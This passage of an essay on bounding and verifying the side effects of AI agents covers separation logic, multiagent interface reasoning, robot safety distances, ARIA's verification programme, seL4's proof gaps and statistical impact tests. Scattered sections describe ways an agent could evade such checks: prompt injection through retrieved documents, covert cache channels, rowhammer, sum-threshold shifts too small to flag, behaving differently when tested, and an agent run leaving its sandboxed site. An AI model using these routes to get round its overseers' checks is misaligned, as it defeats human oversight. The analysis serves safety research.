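The violation rates stayed fairly close to their targets, and at the loosest target the agent lost no reward. But the rule has to let harm happen to find the right weight. With a step size of 0.1 and a target of 5%, a full violation raises the weight by 0.095 and each clean step lowers it by 0.005, so 19 clean steps cancel the increase from one violation. A heating controller would have to blow the fuse to learn how much weight to put on avoiding that, and it might blow the fuse again after enough evenings without a violation. Somebody also has to notice each violation, which is hardest for effects far from the agent. Overman and Bayati say that the method is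 not well suited to very rare catastrophes.

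## Proving the bound in a model of the physical world

A checker who can prove that the controller never overloads the fuse doesn't need to wait for a blackout to find out how likely one is. But the proof is about a world model, so it holds in the real building only if the model includes every way that one thing there can affect another. Software is the easiest place to start, because engineers build computer memory so that writing to one cell doesn't change the others.

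### What a command leaves unchanged

Suppose $x$ and $y$ name memory cells that hold 0, and a command writes 2 into the cell named $x$. The cell named $y$ still holds 0 only if it is a different cell, and in many programming languages two names can refer to the same one. A checker of a large program cannot rule out every such overlap one at a time. AI researchers had already met a similar difficulty in the frame problem, which is how to describe an action without listing everything it doesn't change.

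John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed *separation logic* to deal with this. A statement $\{P\}\,C\,\{Q\}$ means that if $P$ is true beforehand, the command $C$ runs without error, and $Q$ is true if and when it finishes. The logic also has a special "and". $P * R$ is true when memory splits into two parts with no cell in common, one satisfying $P$ and the other $R$. The *frame rule* is then

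$$\frac{\{P\}\; C\; \{Q\}}{\{P * R\}\; C\; \{Q * R\}}$$

A checker who has proved the top line may conclude the bottom line for any $R$, so whatever was true of the rest of memory stays true. The lecture notes *Software Specification* apply the rule to the two cells. The command takes "$x$ is 0" to "$x$ is 2", so it also takes "$x$ is 0 and, separately, $y$ is 0" to "$x$ is 2 and, separately, $y$ is 0". (The rule also requires that $C$ doesn't modify any program variable that $R$ mentions, because $*$ divides up memory cells but not variables.)

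The rule is sound only if commands behave locally in two respects. A command that runs without error on a small piece of memory must also do so when more memory is present. Anything it does in the larger memory must be something it could have done in the smaller one, with the extra cells unchanged. Ordinary reads and writes meet both conditions. A memory allocator that always returns the lowest free address violates the second, because filling some distant cells changes the address it returns. The theory therefore lets the allocator return any free address, so that no proof can rely on a particular one.

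Separation logic also treats a command's use of an existing cell that $P$ doesn't describe as an error. A proof of $\{P\}\,C\,\{Q\}$ therefore shows that the command stays within its permitted region. Most of the methods for limiting agents have to assume that the agent stays within its region.

This makes checking modular. O'Hearn explains in *Separation Logic* that the frame rule lets a checker confine a proof to the cells that a piece of code uses, which he calls its footprint. A procedure that uses three cells needs a proof about only those three, even if the program has a billion cells. If a programmer rewrites the procedure, the checker has to redo only that proof, as long as the new version satisfies the same $P$ and $Q$. O'Hearn argues in *Scalable Specification and Reasoning* that verification will not scale without this kind of modularity.

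The heater in flat 0 has no useful frame, because its footprint eventually covers the whole row. But an approximate version of the rule still holds. If flat 10's temperature is at least 0.01 degrees inside its allowed range under the baseline, it stays in that range when the controller warms flat 0 by up to ten degrees.

### Two sides and an interface

*Local Causal Reasoning in Multiagent Systems* (Chakraborty, Caulfield and Pym, 2025) extends this style of reasoning from memory cells to systems of several agents. Each system consists of components, and each component has a rule for its next behaviour and a fixed list of the other components that affect it. An *interface-cut* divides the components into two sides that overlap in an interface. Interface components may depend only on one another. Any other component may depend only on components on its own side, including those in the interface.

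A change to the system replaces the rules of some components, such as when an agent switches to a new policy. If the change affects only components on the right-hand side and does not alter the interface, every fact the checker has established about the left-hand side at that moment remains true.

The condition on the interface is strict enough to rule out every flat. Flat 5, for example, sits between the flats on either side, but it doesn't qualify because its temperature depends on flats 4 and 6. If flat 5 had a heater and a cooler strong enough to hold it at exactly 20 °C, its temperature would no longer depend on its neighbours, and no heat from flat 0 could reach flat 6 through the walls.

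The main example is a language-model workflow in which some components find documents and others write an answer from them. The interface is a port that holds the text passed to the writing side. A programmer can replace the search component without changing any fact about the writing side, as long as the text in the port stays the same. The guarantee no longer applies in the case that matters most for safety, when the new search component finds a document containing malicious instructions and that text goes into the port.

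A guard component blocks unsafe drafts before they leave the workflow. Components update one at a time, so a draft could become unsafe after the guard approves an earlier version. The proof covers all later steps only if the guard checks again at every step that can change the draft.

An agent could also defeat this kind of reasoning by creating a new channel. The logic lets a change replace a component's rule but not extend the list of things that affect it, so it doesn't cover a controller that obtains a tenant's phone number. Chakraborty, Caulfield and Pym prove that two systems that match step by step satisfy the same statements, but their proof excludes statements that use the operator that separates the two sides. They name fixed interfaces and the lack of numbers as their main limitations. Without numbers, a leak of a hundredth of a degree violates the conditions just as a blown fuse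 does.

### How far a person must be from a robot

Factory engineers use a physical, numerical version of this reasoning. ISO 10218-2, the current standard for industrial robot cells (ISO, 2025), has a mandatory annex on the distance between a person and a moving robot. The robot must be able to stop before the person can reach it. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues explain in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) that the 2011 edition did not cover robots and people working together. A separate specification filled that gap in 2016, and the 2025 edition includes most of it.

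For constant speeds and steady braking, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, give the required distance as

$$S_p = (v_h + v_r)\,T_r + \frac{v_r}{a}\left(v_h + \frac{v_r}{2}\right) + E$$

Here $v_h$ and $v_r$ are the speeds of the person and the robot, $T_r$ is the robot's reaction time and $a$ is how hard it brakes, so braking takes a time of $v_r/a$. The first term is how much closer the two get while the robot reacts, and the second is how much closer they get while it brakes. $E$ allows for an arm or other body part that gets past the sensor before it reacts, and for errors in measuring where the person and the robot are. In their example the robot moves at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 2 metres per second squared:

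| Contribution | Calculation | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Both move while the robot reacts | (1.6 + 1.0) × 0.2 | 0.52 |
| Both move while the robot brakes | (1.0 ÷ 2.0) × (1.6 + 0.5) | 1.05 |
| Reach and measurement error | given | 0.33 |
| Total | | 1.90 |

The walking speed of 1.6 metres per second comes from another standard, ISO 13855. DGUV, the German accident insurers' association, also uses this speed for sensors that monitor a three-dimensional zone. A real installation would need measured stopping times and sensor errors in place of these illustrative values.

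Every extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 0.26 metres to the required separation, so a slow AI model in the control loop means the robot needs more space. Yang and colleagues imagine a workstation with only 1.5 metres available, where this robot would be too dangerous to use. The designers could improve the brakes, move the sensors, put up a barrier or slow the robot down. Solving the formula for $v_r$ gives a top speed of about 0.72 metres per second.

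This calculation works because the problem is narrow. It covers only collisions, and not, for example, injuries from a part that the robot throws. Engineers can measure or cap the speeds, and they don't need to know the worker's intentions because the formula allows for the worker walking straight at the robot at any moment. A collision with one worker also doesn't cause collisions with others, so $R$, in the terms used for amplifiers, is zero.

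The standard applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and where the people allowed near the robot are working adults. If a child ran towards the robot at 3 metres per second, the required distance would be 2.88 metres.

The bound is no longer certain when one of the numbers is unknown. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), a walking robot's stopping time depends on its balancing software and on where it is in its stride, and nobody has certified either. The robot can also walk towards the person. The paper therefore limits the robot's route and speed, uses the longest measured stopping time, and doesn't call the resulting distance certified. The longest measured time is weaker than a proven maximum because a later stop may take longer.

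### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple and co-authors, 2024) proposes proving such bounds for AI systems in general. The approach has three parts. The world model describes how the AI's outputs affect the world, and the safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or that its probability of failing to do so is at most a certain value.

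The proposal is the basis of a programme at ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's plan of May 2026, calls the proof a certificate, meaning an argument that a computer can check efficiently. The specification can refer to a baseline. One example in the plan is an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing.

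Finding a certificate can be far harder than checking it. An AI that nobody fully trusts can therefore do the searching, as long as the program that checks the result is small and trustworthy. For the heated row, a certificate fits in a few lines. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the excess temperature of an unheated flat changes in one step from $e_i$ to

$$e_i' = 0.75\,e_i + 0.1\,(e_{i-1} + e_{i+1})$$

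The claim is that flat $d$ never gets more than $10/2^d$ degrees above its baseline. This is true at the start, when every excess is zero. If it is true at one step, then at the next step the excess in flat $d$ is at most

$$\left(0.75 + 0.1 \times 2 + 0.1 \times \tfrac{1}{2}\right) \times \frac{10}{2^d} = \frac{10}{2^d}$$

So as long as the controller keeps flat 0 within ten degrees of its baseline, the claim stays true and flat 10 never warms by more than 0.01 degrees. The argument doesn't depend on how the controller plans or what its objective is.

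Locality allows the checker to leave most of the world out of the model. Suppose the checker predicts the temperature of flat 1 using a model of only flats 0 to 5, and assumes only that flat 6 stays within ten degrees of its baseline. Once temperatures settle, the uncertainty about flat 6 causes an error of at most 0.23 degrees either way in the prediction for flat 1. With flats 0 to 10 in the model and the same assumption about flat 11, the error is at most 0.007 degrees. The checker can therefore choose the size of the model to suit the accuracy required.

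But someone still has to justify the figure of ten degrees at the model's edge, and the error shrinks on its way in only because heat fades as it spreads. In a model of a spreading rumour, an error at the edge could grow as it moved inward.

### Whether people, software and biology fit

Andrew Dickson argued against such proofs in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Dickson claimed that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, it would be very hard to measure the starting conditions accurately enough to prove strong guarantees about the real world.

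People are the hardest part of the row to model. No equation gives the probability that the tenant of flat 1 turns up the heating after reading a message, and that probability may depend on a single word. Software follows exact rules, but one faulty line among millions can let an agent take over a machine, and a simplified model would probably leave that line out. In biology, a small genetic change can make a virus spread more easily, and everyone it infects may infect others. People, software and biology can all amplify small effects, so they are also where leaving out the rest of the world is least safe.

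Supporters of the approach reply that a world model can allow for everything that might happen instead of predicting what will. ARIA wants models that err on the side of including too many possibilities, and Ammann wants them to represent uncertainty that nobody can put a probability on. While the system runs, a monitor can compare what happens with what the model allows, and a backup controller can take over from the main one.

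The robot standard shows that this can work even with people in the model. It works there because the only thing that matters about the person is how fast they can reach the robot. If the tenants might do anything after reading a message, they might blow the fuse, so the verifier has to reject every message, including a fire warning. A monitor helps only if it detects the departure from the model while there is still time to act. The critics therefore seem right about open-ended work among people, but the supporters have a good answer for tasks where a crude limit on what people can do is enough.

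Ammann's plan partly concedes the point by suggesting that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness in fields such as epidemiology and macroeconomics, where the causal structure is uncertain. A consistent model can still be wrong about the world. The plan also notes that as AI takes over the work of proving, people will have to put most of their trust in the specifications and the assumptions around them. One of those assumptions is that the influence graph has no missing arrows, and a faster prover won't detect a missing one.

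### ARIA's move towards software

The programme's original aim, in 2024, was to show that AI could work in the physical economy under mathematical guarantees. It was also meant to build agreement that powerful AI should run only behind a verified "gatekeeper". By late 2026 its emphasis had changed.

ARIA had planned to give £18 million to one organisation to develop the necessary machine learning. It stopped the selection in November 2025 because it expected many of these capabilities to arrive soon anyway (ARIA, 2025). ARIA redirected the money to tools for building models and checking proofs. Ammann, who has since taken over from Dalrymple as director, writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has also become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

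The first application is cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, £22 million of the programme's £59 million pays for eight projects to prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. Their targets include systems for containing AI agents. ARIA dropped a planned second round of projects on systems that combine software with physical processes, but first-round projects will run to completion. Energy grids and clinical trials remain possible uses for the tools.

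The programme will therefore probably have produced more evidence about software than about the physical world when it ends in late 2027. That doesn't settle the argument with the critics, because ARIA's stated reason is the speed of AI progress, not any failure to model physical systems.

### What the seL4 proof leaves out

Software is a sensible place to look for early success. Ammann points to seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls what each program may do). In an American research programme, seL4 and other verified components withstood long, determined attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

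In 2013, Toby Murray and colleagues completed a machine-checked proof that the seL4 kernel, if set up correctly, keeps programs isolated from one another. Roughly, if one program has no permitted channel to another, and two runs of the system differ only in what the first program does, then the second has access to the same data in both runs. The proof covers the kernel's 8,830 lines of C code, so it rules out mistakes in the code as well as in the design. This comes close to proving that a software version of Cohen's sealed room has no gaps.

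However, the proof assumes that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and a small amount of low-level code work correctly, and it doesn't model how long operations take. Programs on the same processor share a cache, a small store of recently used data. One program can fill the cache or leave it alone, and another can tell which by timing its own reads. Repeating this sends a message one bit at a time without violating the theorem. David Cock and colleagues measured such channels on seL4 in 2014, using 2,000 hours of observations. They found that defences that had worked well on older processors were less effective on newer ones.

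An agent that uses this channel needs an accomplice to receive the message. Without one, it could still break the hardware's isolation and so cause effects that the theorem's model leaves out. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues found that repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip can change bits in neighboring rows, which happened in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. The program reads only cells it is allowed to read, which in the model changes nothing outside its region, but the frame rule fails in the chip because electric charge leaks between rows.

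## Testing whether effects have stayed inside the bound

A checker who has no proof, or who doubts a proof's assumptions, can measure the building itself. A proof covers only the routes of influence in its model, so it can miss something like charge leaking between rows of a memory chip. A thermometer in flat 10 registers extra warmth however it arrived. But the measurements cover only what the controller did during the test, and ordinary temperature changes can hide a small effect.

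### How much an action changes what happens next

A robot arm can move an object on a table only when it is close enough to touch it. Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, measure this kind of influence separately for each situation. Suppose the world is in state $s$ and the agent picks its action $A$ at random. The *causal action influence* on object $j$ is the conditional mutual information between the action and the object's next state $S'_j$:

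$$C^j(s) = I(S'_j; A \mid S = s) = \mathbb{E}_{a}\Big[D\big(P(S'_j \mid s, a)\,\|\,P(S'_j \mid s)\big)\Big]$$

Here $D$ is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The formula compares a forecast made with knowledge of the action to one made without it, and averages the difference over actions. If the action makes no difference to the object, the two forecasts are the same and the influence is zero. If the controller tosses a coin to decide whether to turn the heater on, and the result can always be inferred from flat 0's next temperature, the controller's influence on flat 0 is one bit.

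Choosing actions at random matters because a controller that never uses its heater would show zero influence, even if the heater could have an effect. Seitzer and colleagues prove that if the influence is zero under one policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, it is zero under all policies. They therefore use uniformly random actions. In practice, they train a neural network to predict the object's next state and compare its predictions for 64 random actions.

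The F1 score measures how well this method identifies the moments when an agent can affect an object. It combines misses and false alarms, and a perfect detector scores 1. With the best choice of threshold, the method scored 0.95 in a simple task where the agent slides an object by bumping into it, and 0.89 with a simulated robot arm. The simulator's own contact signal scored 0.88 and 0.73 on the same two tasks, respectively. For the arm, the correct answers were estimates based on how far the arm could move in one step.

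The researchers wanted robots to learn faster, so they rewarded influence instead of penalising it. An arm rewarded only for its influence over an object learned to grasp it, lift it and hold it in the air within 2,000 episodes. When they added this reward to a task's reward, the arm reached a 60% success rate about four times as fast. An agent that maximised the measure gained real control, which is some evidence that the measure tracks it.

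The measure's main weakness in the heated row is that it covers only one step. Heat from the heater takes two steps to reach flat 1, so the controller's measured influence on flat 1 is zero in every state, even though flat 1 ends up five degrees warmer. Seitzer and colleagues suggest measuring influence between objects next. *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this by comparing predictions of one object's next state with and without information about another object. A checker could use these measurements to trace the heat from the heater to flat 0 and on to flat 1. *CAIMAN* (2025) keeps the original one-step measure and uses it to encourage a mobile robot to move to places where it can affect objects.

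This measure is an average, like the strength of an arrow in an influence graph, so it gives little weight to rare effects. Sampling can also miss them. If one heater setting in 1,000 would blow the fuse, a sample of 64 random settings will miss it 94% of the time. The method also needs to observe the world's full state and have an accurate model. Seitzer and colleagues found that neural networks sometimes struggle to learn how actions affect objects. If a network misses such a link, the measure will be zero even though the action has an effect.

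### Acting at random to find out

Records of normal operation can also suggest influence where there is none. On cold evenings both the controller and the tenants heat more, so heating in flat 40 rises and falls with the controller's even if neither affects the other. Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026), in *Discovering What You Can Control*, remove such false links by making the agent act at random, because the weather cannot influence a random choice.

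The test compares 80 runs of 200 steps under a simple exploratory policy with 80 runs of the same length under completely random actions, for a total of 32,000 steps. For each variable, it calculates the typical change over 1, 5 and 10 steps and checks whether this differs between the two sets of runs. A statistical correction keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged variables to about 5%.

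In simulated robot tasks with up to 100 irrelevant variables, an average of 95% of the variables the randomised test flagged were ones the agent could affect, and the test found 95% of all such variables. Another experiment included a hidden cause that influenced both the agent's actions and 12 variables outside the agent's control. A method based on ordinary statistical dependence wrongly flagged an average of 8.5 of the 12, and its F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.40. The randomised test had an F1 score of 0.95. It also reliably detected variables that owed only about 5% of their variation to the agent.

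Liu and colleagues want agents to ignore what they cannot control, so missing a controllable variable usually matters little for their purpose, but it is the worst mistake for a safety checker. Their test missed a quarter of the controllable variables in a hopping robot, and its statistical correction limits false alarms, not misses. The standard version also measures only how much a variable moves around, so in the row it can miss a flat that becomes and stays warmer but whose temperature varies as much as before. Liu and colleagues detect such variables by also comparing averages.

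Random heater settings could blow the fuse during the test, and Liu and colleagues note that exploring on real hardware requires a safe method. Random actions can also miss effects that a capable agent could plan. They would almost never enter a correct 50-bit password, so the test would show no influence over anything the password protects.

### Why empowerment is a poor measure of impact

Empowerment, the most information an agent can pass to its future surroundings, is also a mutual information:

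$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{\pi} I(A; S' \mid S = s)$$

The maximum is over all the ways $\pi$ the agent might choose its actions, and $S'$ is the future state of its surroundings. Amodei and colleagues considered penalising empowerment to keep agents out of positions where they could easily do harm. For example, a cleaning robot should probably not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if it doesn't plan to spill any.

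An agent can have low empowerment and still have a large impact. If all it can do is choose whether to press a button that cuts the power to a million houses, it has at most one bit of empowerment. An agent can also have high empowerment and little impact. If somebody writes down everything it does, its empowerment is the maximum possible, even if the notebook is the only thing it changes. Penalizing empowerment could also backfire, because an agent can reduce its empowerment by breaking a vase now, which removes the option of breaking it later.

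Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, show that empowerment can be just as misleading about people. In their example, a robot chooses which of two sets of controls will respond to a person. One is a board of seven switches that affect nothing the person cares about. The other lets the person reach any of four goals. The person has three steps and can flip at most one switch in each, so the board gives $3\log_2 8 = 9$ bits of empowerment. The useful controls give only $\log_2 13$, or about 3.7 bits. A robot maximising the person's empowerment would therefore choose the useless board.

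Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, estimate a related quantity from transcripts of agents at work. They measure how much knowing an agent's action improves predictions of what the agent will see later. The estimate uses the agent's actual behaviour instead of the maximum over all possible behaviour, so it can miss abilities the agent hasn't used. In small games where they could calculate the right answer, the estimates ranked situations nearly correctly.

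One test used the administration pages of an online shop, where the agent had to find a username and password and log in. The estimated mutual information averaged 0.27 bits when the agent entered valid details and −0.09 bits when it entered invalid ones. (True mutual information is never negative, but an estimate can be.) A checker could look for such jumps to find moments when an agent gains access to something new.

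But high scores can have other causes. One model scored high on tasks in a copy of Reddit partly because 40% of its runs left the copy for real websites. In another test, small models scored high because their invalid requests produced many different error messages. Song and colleagues also warn that empowerment doesn't capture indirect influence through other agents' beliefs and decisions, such as the spread of a rumour.

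### Ten thousand small changes

A checker can measure every variable correctly and still overlook a large effect made of many small ones. In *Sum-threshold attacks*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (TsviBT, 2023) describes cases in which harm depends on the sum of many events, but people respond only to single events above some threshold. In a distributed denial-of-service attack, for example, each request to a website looks legitimate, but together the requests overload it. One commenter gave the example of arguing that a lost earring is not in Texas because it is not in this cubic centimetre of Texas, nor in that one, and so on. If the earring is in Texas, nearly every step of the argument is still true, so spot checks would probably miss the false one.

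Side effects can take this form without any attacker. Suppose a heating company installs the same controller in 10,000 homes, making each home use slightly more gas than it needs to. The checker has one reading of gas use per home, measured in standard deviations from its expected value. The readings are independent and follow a bell curve, and the controllers raise each one by 0.1. The number of readings more than three standard deviations from their expected values rises from about 27 to about 28.

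A common overall test adds up the squares of the readings. For $n$ readings shifted by $a$, this total rises by $na^2$, and its own standard deviation is about $\sqrt{2n}$:

$$\frac{na^2}{\sqrt{2n}} = \frac{10{,}000 \times 0.01}{141} \approx 0.7$$

Chance alone produces a rise this large about one time in four. The plain sum of the readings rises by $na$ and has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n}$:

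$$\frac{na}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{10{,}000 \times 0.1}{100} = 10$$

Chance would practically never produce that. The table shows both rises in standard deviations of the total concerned, for the same shift of 0.1 per home:

| Number of homes | Rise in the sum of squares | Rise in the plain sum |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.07 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.7 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 7.1 | 100 |

Across 10,000 homes, a checker can easily see the change by adding up the gas bills, but not by looking at single homes or at the sum of squares. If half the homes used more gas and half used less by the same amount, the total would not reveal the change either, and the checker would need to compare the right two groups of homes.

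A checker who doesn't know which total to test can try a million of them and keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5% by ignoring anything below about 5.5 standard deviations. A rise of 10 standard deviations would still stand out. But trying every possible pattern of increases and decreases doesn't work, because even in pure noise the best-fitting pattern gives a total of about 80 standard deviations, which would hide a real effect of 10.

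*Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Random Samples* (Smirnov, 2024) calculates how large the shifts must be before a checker can detect them without knowing which readings went up and which went down. If the shifts don't depend on the readings, the checker can detect them from the sum of squares once they are well above $n^{-1/4}$ standard deviations. For 10,000 readings that threshold is 0.1, so the shifts in the gas example are borderline.

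Shifts are much harder to detect if whoever makes them sees the readings first. Smirnov proves that, for a large number $n$ of readings, a reliable test exists when every shift is somewhat larger than $\pi/\sqrt{\ln n}$, and that no test works when every shift is smaller than $\pi/\sqrt{2\ln n}$. For 10,000 readings these formulas give about 1.04 and 0.73 standard deviations, but only as a rough guide, because the theorem is about very large samples. More data helps little, since even with a million readings the upper figure falls only to 0.85, while the threshold for shifts made without seeing the readings falls to 0.03.

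These limits apply to a checker with no particular total in mind. Someone who watches the total that people care about will notice if it rises by 10 standard deviations, however the shifts came about.

### Choosing what to watch

A commenter on TsviBT's post who works in auditing explained that auditors must judge whether errors in a company's accounts matter in aggregate, even if each is too small to matter alone. Someone checking heating controllers could similarly track total gas use, complaints and cold-related hospital admissions. Somebody has to choose these totals and pay to collect the data, which may involve metering homes without the tenants' consent.

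Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest a more general statistic that compares how often people achieve what they are trying to do with how often this would happen by chance. In the row, it could track how often each flat reaches the temperature its tenant has chosen. It would fall if the fuse blew or the controller took over a thermostat, even if nobody had predicted either. However, the checker needs to know what people were trying to do. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also intend the statistic as a measurement, not as something to train an agent on.

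Real totals are also noisier than in the calculation above, because a cold week raises gas use everywhere. If the correlation between any two homes' gas use is just 0.01, the standard deviation of the total grows from 100 to about 1,005, so the same rise is only about one standard deviation instead of 10.

Randomising which controllers are on largely solves this problem. Suppose 5,000 homes chosen at random use the new controller and the other 5,000 keep their old thermostats. A cold week affects both groups equally, so it cancels out of the difference between their averages. That difference is 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.02, which puts it five standard deviations from zero. However, half the homes go without the new controller during the test.

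The comparison also hides any effect that reaches both groups. If the new controllers caused a blackout in the whole city, all the homes would go cold and the difference between the groups would be zero. A randomised test of locality therefore has to assume some locality, because it needs a comparison group that the agent cannot affect.

With only one building, the checker can instead turn the controller on or off at random each day. The warmth from one day must fade before the next day's measurement. In the original row, at most 1% of the largest temperature difference remains after 90 steps without heating. With the better insulation considered earlier, which cuts $\beta$ to 0.004, reaching that 1% limit takes about 1,150 steps.

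Small effects also take many days to detect. Suppose temperatures settle within a day and each flat's temperature varies randomly by about one degree from day today. The test has to last about a year for the effect on flat 5, about 0.31 degrees, to reach three standard deviations. The effect halves with each further flat, which quadruples the time needed, so flat 10 would take about a thousand years. For effects this small, the checker has to rely on calculation. Tests are more useful for finding large effects that the calculation left out, such as a blown fuse.

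Keeping some of the measurements secret makes it harder for an agent to hold the watched variables at their baseline while others change. Smirnov's thresholds suggest that it also helps to keep the readings from the agent until after it has acted. But outsiders cannot assess a test they aren't allowed to see, and an agent may guess an obvious measurement such as gas use. Secret measurements also become less useful if designers keep retraining or replacing agents that do badly on them, because this may produce an agent that does well on those measurements and badly elsewhere.

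Delayed effects require a longer test. If no heat escapes outdoors, flat 10 is about 1.1 degrees warmer after 200 steps, the length of Liu and colleagues' runs, but five degrees warmer after roughly 1,100 steps. A long wait gives unrelated events more time to obscure the result, and the designers may have replaced the agent by then. If the effect grows, as a rumour does, waiting also lets it spread.

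### When a passed test doesn't carry over

A test has to use the model, memory and tools that people will deploy. Song and colleagues gave agents 182 tasks that required logging in to the online shop. GPT-4o-mini failed to log in, and so did the larger GPT-4o when it had no memory of earlier steps. When GPT-4o could remember just one previous step, it logged in 137 times. Someone who tested only the weaker agents could have concluded that the login page would keep agents out. All these models are old, and current agents can do far more.

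Even with the same agent, a clean record is weak evidence about rare events. A controller with a 1% chance of blowing the fuse each evening still has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 evenings without doing so, so a checker cannot confidently rule out that level of risk after 300 evenings without a blown fuse. If a new version of the controller plans differently, the count has to start again. An agent may also behave differently if it can tell it is being tested, which is a reason to keep measuring after deployment.

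A small test environment can hide amplifiers. In a building with five flats, a rumour stops after five households, which a checker may mistake for fading influence, but in the full row it can reach all 81. Some physical limits are also reached only at full size, since a fuse that five heaters never overload may blow when 81 are running. The environment may also be larger than the checker believes, as Anthropic discovered in 2026 when its test systems had a live internet connection.
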